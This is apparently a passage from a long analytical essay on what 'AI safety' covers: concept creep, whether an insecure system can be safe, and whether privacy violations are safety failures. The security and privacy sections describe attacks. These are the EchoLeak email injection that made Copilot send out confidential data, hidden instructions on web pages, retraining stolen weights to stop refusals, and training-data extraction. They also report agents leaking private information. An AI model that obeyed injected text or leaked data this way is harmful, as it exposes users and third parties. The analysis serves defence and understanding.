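They recommend joint work on problems that both fields already have, such as misleading benchmarks and models that nobody can explain, rather than the merger that Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose. They also warn that a tidy division of labour can leave some problems that neither field addresses. For example, if an attacker corrupts a hiring tool's training data so that the tool rejects older applicants, fairness researchers may leave the attack to security researchers, who may in turn leave the discrimination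 to fairness researchers.

### Safety beyond the machine

Some supporters of a broad definition think the narrow one also leads researchers to study the wrong thing. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson observed that large AI companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that technical research alone could not limit the dangers of advanced AI and called for a sociotechnical approach, which also examines the people and institutions around the software.

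A technical test of a program that looks for fraud among people who claim state benefits might show that it wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants. A sociotechnical study would also cover whether the office stops their payments immediately, whether they can reach a human being and how long an appeal takes, because these determine whether a false alarm leads to an annoying letter or an eviction.

That is a persuasive case for a method, but Lazar and Nelson also argue for a wider scope. They say that companies and others use digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe includes dealing with "risks to those values, too". One can accept the method without the wider scope. Aviation investigators, for example, study airlines' schedules and how captains treat their co-pilots in order to prevent crashes.

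Fearnley and Habli quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which similarly called on the British government in 2023 to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety. The institute listed four types of harm. Accidents include self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring software. Misuse includes people spreading misinformation with AI. Structural harms are changes to politics, society or the economy, such as the erosion of democratic institutions. Upstream harms arise while companies are making a system, such as poor treatment of workers.

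Upstream harms show most clearly the difference between safety as a field and safety as a property. Suppose two companies sell identical chatbots, but one of them underpaid the people who labelled its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute would count research on the labellers' conditions as AI safety, and so would Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who include harm from development. Customers would say that the company had behaved badly, but few would say that its chatbot was less safe to use than the other.

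### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety", as people apply it to AI, has undergone concept creep, but they don't defend a definition of their own. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. People later applied the word to milder cases, such as single or unintended acts (vertical creep), and to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online (horizontal creep).

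Fearnley and Habli use the engineering sense of safety, taken from safety science, as the baseline for judging whether the concept has widened. They chose it because many researchers see AI safety as a continuation of this tradition, industrial standards for electronics and cars already use its definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means. This sense of safety covers severe psychological injury, including trauma, as well as physical injury. Engineers also try to prevent mental overload, such as when a cockpit display gives a pilot too much information.

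Relative to this baseline, the concept of safety in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, or unfairness affecting whole groups or institutions, such as biased lending or propaganda that undermines elections. Even the British AI Safety Institute, which Nelson accused of narrowing the term, listed biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as another horizontal extension. The concept has also crept vertically to include milder effects on mental wellbeing, such as loneliness, anxiety or dependence on a chatbot.

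They attribute the change mainly to the technology. A nuclear power station is a largely closed system that follows known procedures, so engineers could list the ways it might hurt people. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything they like and adapts to each one. It can therefore affect moods and opinions in ways a reactor can't, and an effect that is mild for most users may be serious for a vulnerable one.

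Fearnley and Habli support their account mostly by comparing the engineers' definition with quotations from AI researchers, governments and campaigners. This is good evidence that these groups use "safety" differently, but weaker evidence that one concept has widened over time. Albergotti reports that a small group used the phrase "AI safety" for most of the 2010s. If that group's usage were the starting point, existential risk would be the original meaning and biased loans would be a later addition. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this by noting that they are also tracking how the meaning of "safety" changes when the word is applied to AI.

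Researchers also disagree about whether conventional safety science covers discrimination. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, says that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter and that this view draws on conventional safety science. Fearnley and Habli see including discrimination as a departure from that tradition.

### Gains and costs

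Fearnley and Habli list fuller risk management among the gains of defining safety this broadly. A team that considers many kinds of harm is more likely to notice how they interact and which ones the company would be trading off against each other. They also expect safety cases, most of which still concentrate on physical harm, to improve. Once "safe" can mean several things, the developer of a companion chatbot has to specify whether its safety case covers emotional dependence, for which users, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

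Defining AI safety as the prevention of all harm from AI creates conflict within the field. Some researchers think that including injustice overloads the field, while others don't want to be associated with the movements that worry about extinction. The definition also blurs the boundaries between AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance. If fairness belongs to both safety and ethics, it may be unclear who has to prevent an unfair decision and who must answer for one afterwards. Researchers may also find it harder to decide which tests measure safety, or to see when a company is trading safety for something else of value. Fearnley and Habli connect this confusion with safetywashing.

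When "safety" covers all harm, careful developers have a reason to specify what they mean by it, which makes their safety cases clearer. The same breadth makes the concept vaguer, because careless developers can use the word without specifying what they mean. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a regulator or customer insists on the details.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good or bad overall. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless", but also that keeping strictly to the traditional definition could miss many real harms from advanced AI. They advise researchers, practitioners and policymakers to state which conception they are using.

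### Whether extinction is an extension

People who fear extinction sometimes accuse others of stretching the word "safety", as Yudkowsky did when he speculated about the motives of people who work on bias. By Fearnley and Habli's baseline, applying the word to extinction is partly a stretch too. But extinction would kill everyone, and death is the clearest harm in the engineers' definition. More deaths make that harm more severe without making it a new kind of harm. Engineers who design dams already have to consider failures that could drown a town.

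Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk covers more than death, including the loss of people's ability to govern their own lives and create things of value. Suppose AI systems permanently took every important decision away from people but kept them healthy, housed and comfortable. Nobody would be injured and no property would be damaged, so an engineer who kept to the baseline would record no harm. Calling that outcome unsafe does extend the concept of safety.

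Haslam's horizontal creep includes the use of a concept in an entirely new context. By that standard, "safety" crept when engineers first applied it to aircraft, yet aircraft safety needs no special defence. All existential risk from AI could likewise be called an extension, because a machine with its own goals is a new source of danger, but that would not by itself mean that including it needs a special defence.

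The same test includes some cases of bias in the engineering sense of safety and excludes others, depending on the loss each one causes. If hospital software underestimates how ill Black patients are and they get treatment too late, their health is damaged, so the baseline covers the case. It probably doesn't cover a bank's software refusing them loans. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that safety specialists did not simply ignore injustice, but treated it as a secondary or contributing concern.

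### Where the definition stops

After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said that the summit's declaration stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun" (University of Oxford, 2023). But he also hoped the declaration was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too narrow. An article in The Conversation suggests that the word had become so broad because it gave competing groups in industry, government and civil society a politically neutral term they could share. They still had to decide how to interpret the values it covered and which should come first.

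Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety more narrowly than the declaration does. They exclude work that uses AI to make life better, such as new forms of political representation, because improving life is different from preventing harm. They also exclude much work on who has the right to exercise power through AI, on explanations that people deserve for their own sake, and on justice for people a system has already harmed.

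This boundary isn't very firm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that research on distortions of democracy and the concentration of power in private hands clearly belongs to AI safety. They could explain that such research counts when its purpose is to prevent harm, but not when it is about who may legitimately rule. But someone who loses a vote or never gets an explanation can usually describe that as a harm too.

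The engineering sense of safety limits the broad definition in another way. In that sense, "safe" means free from *unacceptable* risk, so a type of harm can count as a safety concern without making every system that causes some of it unsafe. Research on abusive chatbot output, for example, belongs to the broad field, but a rare rude reply to a healthy adult is a small harm that most people would tolerate. A chatbot that regularly taunts a suicidal teenager poses a much graver risk and would be unsafe by the same threshold.

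The threshold is less helpful with lost jobs. Suppose a translation program puts a thousand translators out of work. Their loss is serious and almost certain, so by likelihood and severity the program looks very unsafe, and the better it translates, the less safe it looks. Counting only harm from malfunctions would avoid this result, but it would also exclude deaths from cigarettes, which kill people while working as designed. It seems more sensible that researchers in the broad field may study unemployment, but an inspector who certifies the program shouldn't fail it for translating well.

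Anyone who set a limit on acceptable unemployment would have to weigh the translators' livelihoods against cheaper books and easier travel. Tasioulas's long list of values would then again be part of deciding what is acceptable. Engineers have long experience deciding which risks of injury are acceptable, but they have no special authority over how many translators a country should employ.

Copyright is harder still, because people disagree about whether training a model on artists' work without consent wrongs the artists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include "data theft" in AI safety, giving the example of companies that do this. But they also say that AI safety research mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. Work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. On that view, lawyers and philosophers would decide whether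 training on a novel wrongs its author, and AI safety researchers might then build a filter to prevent it.

This arrangement partly answers Tasioulas, since the field wouldn't have to settle every question of value by itself. It also means that the scope of AI safety changes whenever a legal or ethical dispute ends. In the meantime, showing that the risk was acceptable would not settle the novelist's claim, because a court would first have to ask whether the company needed permission, however small the loss.

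## Whether a system must be secure before it can be called safe

People face the question of whether an insecure system can be safe however narrowly or broadly they define AI safety. Many security professionals answer with the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe", which is older than the chatbots they now apply it to. It was the subtitle of *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), a paper about systems such as railways, power grids and medical devices.

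Engineers in these industries had long treated security as a separate discipline. They assumed that malware couldn't affect a safety system because its hardware and software were custom-built, or that an "air gap" (no connection to outside networks) kept attackers away. Bloomfield and colleagues replied that safety systems now ran on off-the-shelf parts and ordinary networks, and that the air gap was often a myth. They attribute the slogan to "stakeholders" who were beginning to argue for it. Their own, milder conclusion is that engineers have to address security explicitly in a significant portion of a safety case.

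### How an attacker undermines a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed each claim in an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, to see what an attacker would change. The hazards stay the same, since a morphine overdose is as dangerous when an intruder causes it as when a faulty valve does. But engineers estimate the likelihood of an overdose from assumptions that may fail when someone attacks the device.

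A safety calculation may assume that protections fail independently. Suppose a drug pump has a dose limit in its software and a separate alarm, and each fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. But if a technician sets both from the same laptop, an intruder who gets into the laptop can switch off both. If that happens on one day in 100,000, the patient loses both protections about eleven times as often as the engineers calculated.

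*Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) describes a real attack that combined failures an engineer might reasonably treat as separate events. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into several Ukrainian power companies and disconnected 30 substations, which cut off power to about 80,000 customers. They also disabled phone systems.

Engineers also assume that the software is intact. Evaluators test a sample pump, then have to claim that the pumps delivered to hospitals are equivalent to it. An attacker in the supply chain can make that claim false without touching the sample. An attacker can also compromise both the pump and the evidence for its safety by corrupting the tools that engineers use to build and check the software, so that a tool inserts malicious code or leaves a flaw out of its report.

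AI developers also depend on long supply chains. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes self-spreading malware that compromised more than 170 software packages in 2026, which together had over 518 million downloads. The malware reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. The attackers stole only limited credentials, but the incident shows that even a leading AI company can't assume its tools haven't been tampered with.

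The last assumption is normal operation. In the original outline, engineers consider how the pump will respond to "all (benign) events", such as a failed component. Bloomfield and colleagues changed the wording to include malicious events. This change matters because attackers' tools improve over time. A manufacturer can measure how fast a seal wears out, but a protection that was strong when the hospital bought the pump may be weak five years later. The hospital may then have to replace a pump that still works.

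### A worked example

One line of probability theory describes what attackers do to an estimate of harm:

P(harm) = P(harm | no attack) × P(no attack) + P(harm | attack) × P(attack)

The total chance of harm is the chance of harm when nobody attacks, multiplied by how often nobody attacks, plus the chance of harm under attack, multiplied by how often attacks happen. Engineers who ignore attackers calculate the chance of harm given no attack, written P(harm | no attack), and treat it as the total.

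Suppose a company runs a health assistant that reads emails and web pages to answer questions about medicines. (The figures here are invented.) It handles 1 million sessions a day and accidentally makes a dangerous error, such as recommending ten times the right dose, in 1 of every 10 million sessions. The company reports this rate, an average of one error every ten days, in its safety case.

Now suppose that 1 session in 100,000 includes hostile text, perhaps because a pill seller has hidden instructions on a web page. That makes ten sessions a day. If the text works in 20% of them, it adds two dangerous answers a day. The total is then 2.1 a day, about 21 times the rate in the safety case.

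The company's figure is accurate for the 99.999% of sessions that nobody attacks. But removing every accidental error would reduce the total only from 2.1 a day to 2.0. The table shows what happens when the attackers or the company change something.

| Situation | Accidental errors a day | Errors from attacks a day | Total compared with the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.1 | 0 | 1 × |
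| Hostile text in 1 session in 100,000, 20% success | 0.1 | 2 | 21 × |
| The company cuts the success rate to 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 × |
| Attackers then spread ten times as much text | 0.1 | 1 | 11 × |

Adding a measured attack rate to the safety case would not repair it, because attackers can change the rate suddenly. Measurement works well for accidents. If the company checks 30 million sessions, about a month's worth, and finds no accidental errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10 million. (When nothing happens in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) But this calculation assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. A criminal who finds a text that works can put it on a thousand web pages overnight, and last month's count puts no limit on how many attacks follow.

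Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are already developing tools to target AI agents. The success rate can also rise, since attackers drop the texts that fail and keep the ones that work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT's research tool that succeeded in 100% of repeated controlled tests.

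The company's own tests may not help much either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of test attacks can contain the same attack many times over. A company that has blocked 10,000 test attacks may therefore have blocked only one distinct attack. Published figures often measure something other than P(attack). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the company Ox Security found prompt injection or a related trick in 22% of flagged MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to other tools. That figure can't be used as P(attack) because it covers only servers already under suspicion.

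Past attacks are still some evidence of how often future ones will occur. Attackers have limited time and money, and banks forecast fraud well enough to set their prices. But a patient can't recover from a fatal dose the way a bank can recover from a year of heavy fraud. It seems more sensible for the company to consider a range of attack rates, including some much worse than it has seen, and to work on P(harm | attack), the part it can control. For example, pharmacy software could reject any dose above a fixed limit, regardless of why the assistant recommended it.

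### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the best-documented cases of prompt injection in a product in use. Copilot is an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider could send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. If Copilot later read the email while answering a question, instructions hidden in it could make Copilot collect confidential information and send it to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

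Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the attack in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

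Microsoft had protected Copilot with a filter to catch injected instructions, another to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction on where the software could fetch content from. The researchers got past all of them with one chain of steps. An engineer who had multiplied the failure rates of these defences, as in the pump example, would have underestimated the risk.

EchoLeak also shows that a clean record proves little. Copilot had the flaw even though nobody had reported an attack of this kind on it before Aim Security's work. But the case is also a problem for the slogan, because more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024 and, as far as anyone knows, no customer lost anything through a flaw that Copilot's own maker called critical.

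Other researchers have since found similar flaws. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation that could make Google's assistant reveal a user's private meetings. Google has also fixed this flaw. In July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four to the same underlying flaw. In *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, François Deruty of the security company Sekoia told the French site Clubic that defences had adapted since EchoLeak but the principle behind the attack still held. Each company fixed the route that researchers had shown it, which is worth doing but doesn't show how many other routes remain.

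### Three versions of the claim

"If it's not secure, it's not safe" can mean at least three things:

- Security is always necessary for safety.
- Security is necessary where an attack could cause unacceptable harm.
- Security is necessary for the evidence of safety to hold.

*The interaction between safety and security* (Hankin, 2017) considers the claim that security is always necessary for safety. Hankin, who directed a security institute at Imperial College London, notes that most people who doubt that an insecure system can be safe come from the security sector. Others reply that engineers can use insecure components safely if they constrain what those components can do.

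A system doesn't always have to be secure to be safe in the engineering sense. For example, a plastic toy dinosaur could recognise a few spoken words and roar, with no network connection, no motor and only a small battery. Anyone with a screwdriver and a cable could replace its software, so it would be insecure. But it would still be safe, because the worst an attacker could do is make it say something rude.

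The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* makes a similar point about a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever its model is, the system can only label pictures, as long as nobody can rewrite the code that limits the model's outputs. The dinosaur's limits are more dependable because no software can give it a motor. But if its software controlled how a lithium battery charged, an attacker might be able to start a fire, so the manufacturer would have to protect that software.

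The slogan becomes true by definition if a defender counts the missing motor as a kind of security, because "secure" then means little more than "unable to do harm".

Some of the engineers who adopted the slogan have also stated it more narrowly. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues write in *Security-Informed Safety* that "if a safety-critical system isn't secure, it isn't safe", which is close to saying that security is necessary where an attack could cause unacceptable harm. Qi and colleagues call security "oftentimes" a precondition for safety, since a breach can lead to harm but doesn't always. This narrower version gives sensible results for the dinosaur and the infusion pump. Whether it makes Copilot unsafe before the fix depends on whether a leak of confidential files counts as unacceptable harm.

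Even this version needs a standard for "secure", because no large system can resist every attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask engineers to state which attackers they are considering and what resources those attackers have. A hospital might require its pumps to resist a thief with ordinary criminal tools but not a foreign intelligence service. Someone still has to justify that choice, just as someone has to justify the size of storm a sea wall is built to withstand.

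None of the three versions implies that a secure system is safe. Suppose the health assistant runs on a hospital network that no attacker can reach, but recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a day, that is 100 dangerous answers daily. Better security would prevent almost none of them, so the hospital would benefit much more from improving the model.

### Being safe and being shown to be safe

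The version about evidence is easiest to understand through a distinction drawn by a commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. If a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard, the car would be equally safe with an identical rod in a world where nobody had written the standard. But using the rod in that world would be foolish, because nobody would have good grounds for relying on it.

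An undefended AI system may be safe if nobody ever attacks it, but its developer can't show that it is safe. Netkachova and Bloomfield make this point when they call a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security. Many insecure systems never hurt anyone, which refutes the claim that a system must be secure to be safe, but doesn't refute Netkachova and Bloomfield's claim about the argument for a system's safety.

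This version applies to the dinosaur too, but its manufacturer can satisfy it with a short passage in the safety case explaining that an attacker who controls the software still can't injure a child. So engineers always have to consider attackers, but they have to keep attackers out only where an attack could do serious harm.

Engineers often don't consider attackers unless prompted. Qi and colleagues point out that American regulators issued cybersecurity guidance for medical devices in 2014, even though manufacturers already had to manage safety risks.

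People who claim that a system is insecure also need evidence, because a demonstration on a laptop can mislead about danger just as a laboratory test can mislead about safety. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a speaker at a security conference, used a flight simulator to show how someone might hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield say that the simulation was unrealistic and that the attack would not have worked on certified flight systems.

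### Stolen model weights

Stolen model weights are a harder case, because the theft leaves the original system unchanged. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse to write malicious software, filters requests, and bans accounts that keep trying. A thief then copies the weights. The company's service is about as safe as before, but the thief can run the copy without the filter and retrain it until it stops refusing.

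Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, note that a company that keeps its model private can monitor what people ask and identify misuse afterwards. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people. Someone who steals the model and runs their own copy avoids both the monitoring and these deterrents.

Whether the theft makes the system unsafe therefore depends on what counts as the system. If it is the company's service, the customers are still fairly safe. If it is the model, wherever it runs, the company's safeguards protected the public only while the weights stayed secret. A safety case that relies on refusals, filters and bans has to include an argument that nobody can steal the model. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated something like this when they added confidentiality to the pump's safety case. They wanted engineers to argue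 that the device doesn't leak information that would unacceptably increase the risk of a successful attack.

The theft also puts the company's customers at some risk. The thief can test attacks on the copy in private, as many times as necessary, and use the successful ones against the real service. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, describes how attackers can get some of the same advantage without breaking in, by querying a model to make a copy and then searching the copy for weaknesses in the original.

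How much a theft matters depends on what the model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging models by marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of other available models and tools. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, the theft costs the company money but adds little danger. If the stolen model can find and exploit flaws that no public model can, the theft could be very dangerous, and the company's tests of its safeguards would be irrelevant to the copy.

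A company can also publish a model's weights on purpose, as many do. Anyone who downloads the model can then remove its safeguards, just as the thief can, even though there has been no security failure in the usual sense. For a model with dangerous abilities, safety depends on who controls the weights. The slogan covers losing that control to a thief, but not a company's decision to give it up.

### When security makes a system less safe

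A door is the usual example of a conflict between safety and security. It has to unlock in a fire so that people can get out, but it should stay locked against intruders. If the lock opens whenever the alarm sounds, a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm, but people may be trapped and die if the door stays locked when the power fails.

Railways and power plants have a similar problem. Netkachova and Bloomfield explain that engineers design many such systems to stop when something goes wrong, because a stationary train is unlikely to hit anything. But this makes it relatively easy for an attacker to shut down the service by convincingly faking a fault. An attacker could likewise shut down an AI assistant that stops whenever it reads suspicious text, just by sending it such text.

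Security updates create another conflict, because a hospital wants to install an urgent fix quickly but the engineers' evidence covers only the version they evaluated. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to show a digital device is still equivalent after a "small" change. A rushed update might introduce an error in the dose calculation, but a six-month evaluation would leave the pump open to attack in the meantime.

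Some of these conflicts have good engineering solutions. A fire door with a push bar opens from the inside and stays locked from the outside, which works because the people who need to get out and the people who must not get in are on different sides of the door. It wouldn't work in a prison, where the people who need to get out in a fire are also the people who must be kept in. Prompt injection is more like the prison, since helpful and hostile emails arrive through the same channel. Reddy and Gujral recommend restricting what Copilot does with outside messages, but acknowledge that it might then ignore some relevant information.

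The worked example shows how a security measure can do more harm than good. Suppose the company installs a filter that stops 90% of the successful attacks, so attacks cause 0.2 cases of harm a day instead of 2. The filter also wrongly blocks 1 ordinary session in 10,000, or about 100 a day. If 2% of the people blocked need urgent advice and come to harm without it, the filter causes 2 new cases a day. The total rises from 2.1 to 2.3 cases a day, so the assistant is slightly less safe even though it is more secure.

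This doesn't refute the claim that safety can depend on security. A hospital still needs to lock its drug cupboard, even if a nurse once lost the key. But a company can't assume that each additional security measure makes its product safer, and it has to count harm to the people the measure locks out.

### Security first, or defences outside the model

Some writers argue that security should take priority because safety depends on it. Tallam calls AI security a "foundational prerequisite" and argues that it should come before safety, transparency and accountability, mainly because an attacker can manipulate even a system whose developers have carefully aligned it with human values. Tallam adds that efforts to make a model's reasoning transparent can expose information that helps attackers, another conflict of the kind described above.

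That argument shows that attackers can undo safety measures, but not that a developer should always fund security first. In the original worked example, attacks cause 20 times as much harm as accidents, so security deserves most of the budget. On the sealed hospital network, it deserves very little. Whichever harm is larger, developers should build some protections early because they are hard to add later.

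Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, treat security and safety as "complementary dimensions", without putting either first. They point out that attackers target both at once, for example by using a prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal data. Cisco sells security products and Tallam is affiliated with a security company, so both papers come from people with a stake in the subject. The two papers still disagree about whether safety depends on security.

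Narayanan and Kapoor start from a different problem, phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model can't distinguish a request for one from a request for a regular email. If a user asks for a polite reminder about a deadline, nothing in the request shows that the attachment will contain malware. Nobody has hacked the model or got round its refusals, so better AI security would make no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside it, for example in the scanners that check incoming email.

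They limit this argument mostly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to prompt injection, which they treat as a different kind of failure. EchoLeak suggests that it applies fairly well to prompt injection too, because the same model would have been harmless in a product that couldn't read confidential files or couldn't send anything out. Reddy and Gujral's remedies are also mostly changes to the product, such as separating outside messages from internal documents and giving the assistant as little access as possible.

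Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security-first papers that training a model to behave well isn't enough, but they differ over what to protect. Tallam wants to protect the AI system from attackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want to protect everyone else from attackers who use AI. A company that followed only Tallam's advice could end up with a very secure model that people can still use to write convincing phishing emails.

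O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Weight theft supports both sides. A company's filters and account bans don't apply to a stolen copy, so the model's own knowledge and capabilities matter. A thief can reverse the training that makes a model refuse requests, but adding knowledge that was never in the model is harder. But potential victims' email scanners work just as well against a stolen model, because the thief doesn't control them.

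## Whether a privacy violation is a safety failure

A leaked file, such as one EchoLeak could have exposed, does not injure anyone by itself. People who agree that the leak is wrong may still disagree about what the file's owner has lost.

### Control and context

On one account, privacy is control over information about oneself. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, argued in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) that people should decide when, how and how much others learn about them. A patient who lets her hospital share her records keeps her privacy because she made the choice, but she loses some if the hospital shares them without asking, even if they only go to another doctor.

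This account works less well when people face more choices than they can consider. Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* explains that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations unless the user turns a setting off. Someone who has never opened the settings menu has agreed to this only in a weak sense. Focusing on control also leaves out third parties. For example, a woman might choose to tell a chatbot about her sister's miscarriage without her sister's consent.

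The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued instead, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), that each social setting has norms for how information should flow, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks those norms. In the developed version of the theory, a flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as "in confidence". The norms of medicine allow a doctor to tell a specialist about a patient's drinking, but not to tell the patient's employer. The theory also covers the sister, who presumably shared her news in confidence.

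Contextual integrity gives less guidance where norms are still forming, as they are for chatbots. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes a norm, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He has a commercial interest in users' trust, though the proposal may still be a good one.

Neither account covers how much a violation hurts. Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, two American law professors, address that question in *Privacy Harms* (2022), partly because courts often dismiss privacy lawsuits when the claimant can't show a harm the judge recognises. They describe seven kinds of harm, only some of which involve the injury or damage that engineers count as harm.

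| Kind of harm | Example | Harm in the engineering sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A stalker finds his victim | Yes |
| Economic | A thief takes out a loan in someone's name | Arguably, as damage to property |
| Psychological | Someone lives in dread after a leak | If severe |
| Reputational | Neighbours learn of an old conviction | No |
| Discrimination | An employer learns of an illness and rejects the applicant | No |
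| Relationship | A patient stops trusting her therapist | No |
| Autonomy | A company uses information in ways people don't know about and can't refuse | No |

### How AI systems expose people

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers compared the output with several terabytes of public web text and counted only long exact matches. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

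The model they tested is long out of date, so the percentage is weak evidence about current models. The more lasting result is that OpenAI's training had taught the model to behave like a helpful assistant without removing what it had memorised. A tester who asked only ordinary questions would have seen almost none of the memorised material.

AI systems can also infer facts that a person never gave. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues collected the comments of 520 Reddit users, and human labellers worked out what they could about each user's age, income, location and other attributes. GPT-4's first guess from the comments agreed with the labellers about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included their answer about 95% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. The labellers were guessing too, so these figures partly measure whether GPT-4 guesses as people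 do. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions that points to Melbourne. A filter that removes names and addresses would not remove this clue.

This case is hard to explain under the control account, because the commuter chose to post every word. Contextual integrity explains it better, because telling other drivers about a bad junction is a different flow of information from giving a stranger one's city, age and income in a single file.

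An agent can also disclose private information that it needs for its work. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) tests for this using 493 situations, based on contextual integrity, that specify who is sending what to whom. A model acts as an assistant with access to a user's messages or calendar and has to finish a task, such as writing an email. The researchers then check whether the email reveals something it shouldn't. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so a model's answers about privacy don't reliably predict what it will do as an agent.

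Nobody attacked the assistants in this test, although an attacker can use a prompt injection to cause the same kind of leak. Conrad Stosz, of the research group Transluce, described the everyday version to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. An employee gives a legitimate instruction to an agent with access to sensitive information, and the agent does something that reveals part of that information.

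### The arguments for and against

The most direct argument for treating privacy violations as safety failures is that they can get people killed. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid Docusearch, a company that sold personal information, to find out where a young woman named Amy Boyer worked. He shot her as she left the office. Docusearch sold him only information and had no wish to hurt anyone, but he needed that information to find her. Less severe harms can happen the same way, as when a thief uses a leaked birth date to get into a bank account.

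Some exposure also seems harmful even if it has no further consequences. A woman whose intimate photographs are on a stranger's phone has lost something, even if he never contacts her.

People affected by a privacy violation can do little to protect themselves. A pedestrian can step out of the way of a delivery robot, but nobody can check what every model has memorised about them, and many of the people in the training data have never used the product. Under ISO and IEC's method for estimating risk, an engineer should rate a danger higher when its victims can't foresee it.

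However, privacy is also a right, and someone can violate it without causing any loss. Suppose a landlord reads his tenant's diary while she is out, puts it back and never mentions it. He has wronged her, but she suffers no injury, loses no money and feels no distress. An engineer who calculated risk as likelihood times severity would get zero. People who care about privacy therefore have good reason to be wary of putting it under safety, because many real violations would then be ignored.

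Two other arguments for excluding privacy are weaker. The first is that privacy has its own law, but so do food, medicines and cars, and contaminated meat is still a safety problem. The second is that engineering definitions of safety omit privacy. Those definitions came from work on products that could burn or crush people but kept no records about them, so they can't settle what is dangerous about a machine that people confide in.

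### An address, a medical chat and an advertising profile

Suppose a woman has moved to another town to hide from a violent former husband, and a chatbot gives him her new address. This is a safety failure even in the engineering sense. The failure happens as soon as he gets the address, because that alone raises her risk of injury. She may also have to move again.

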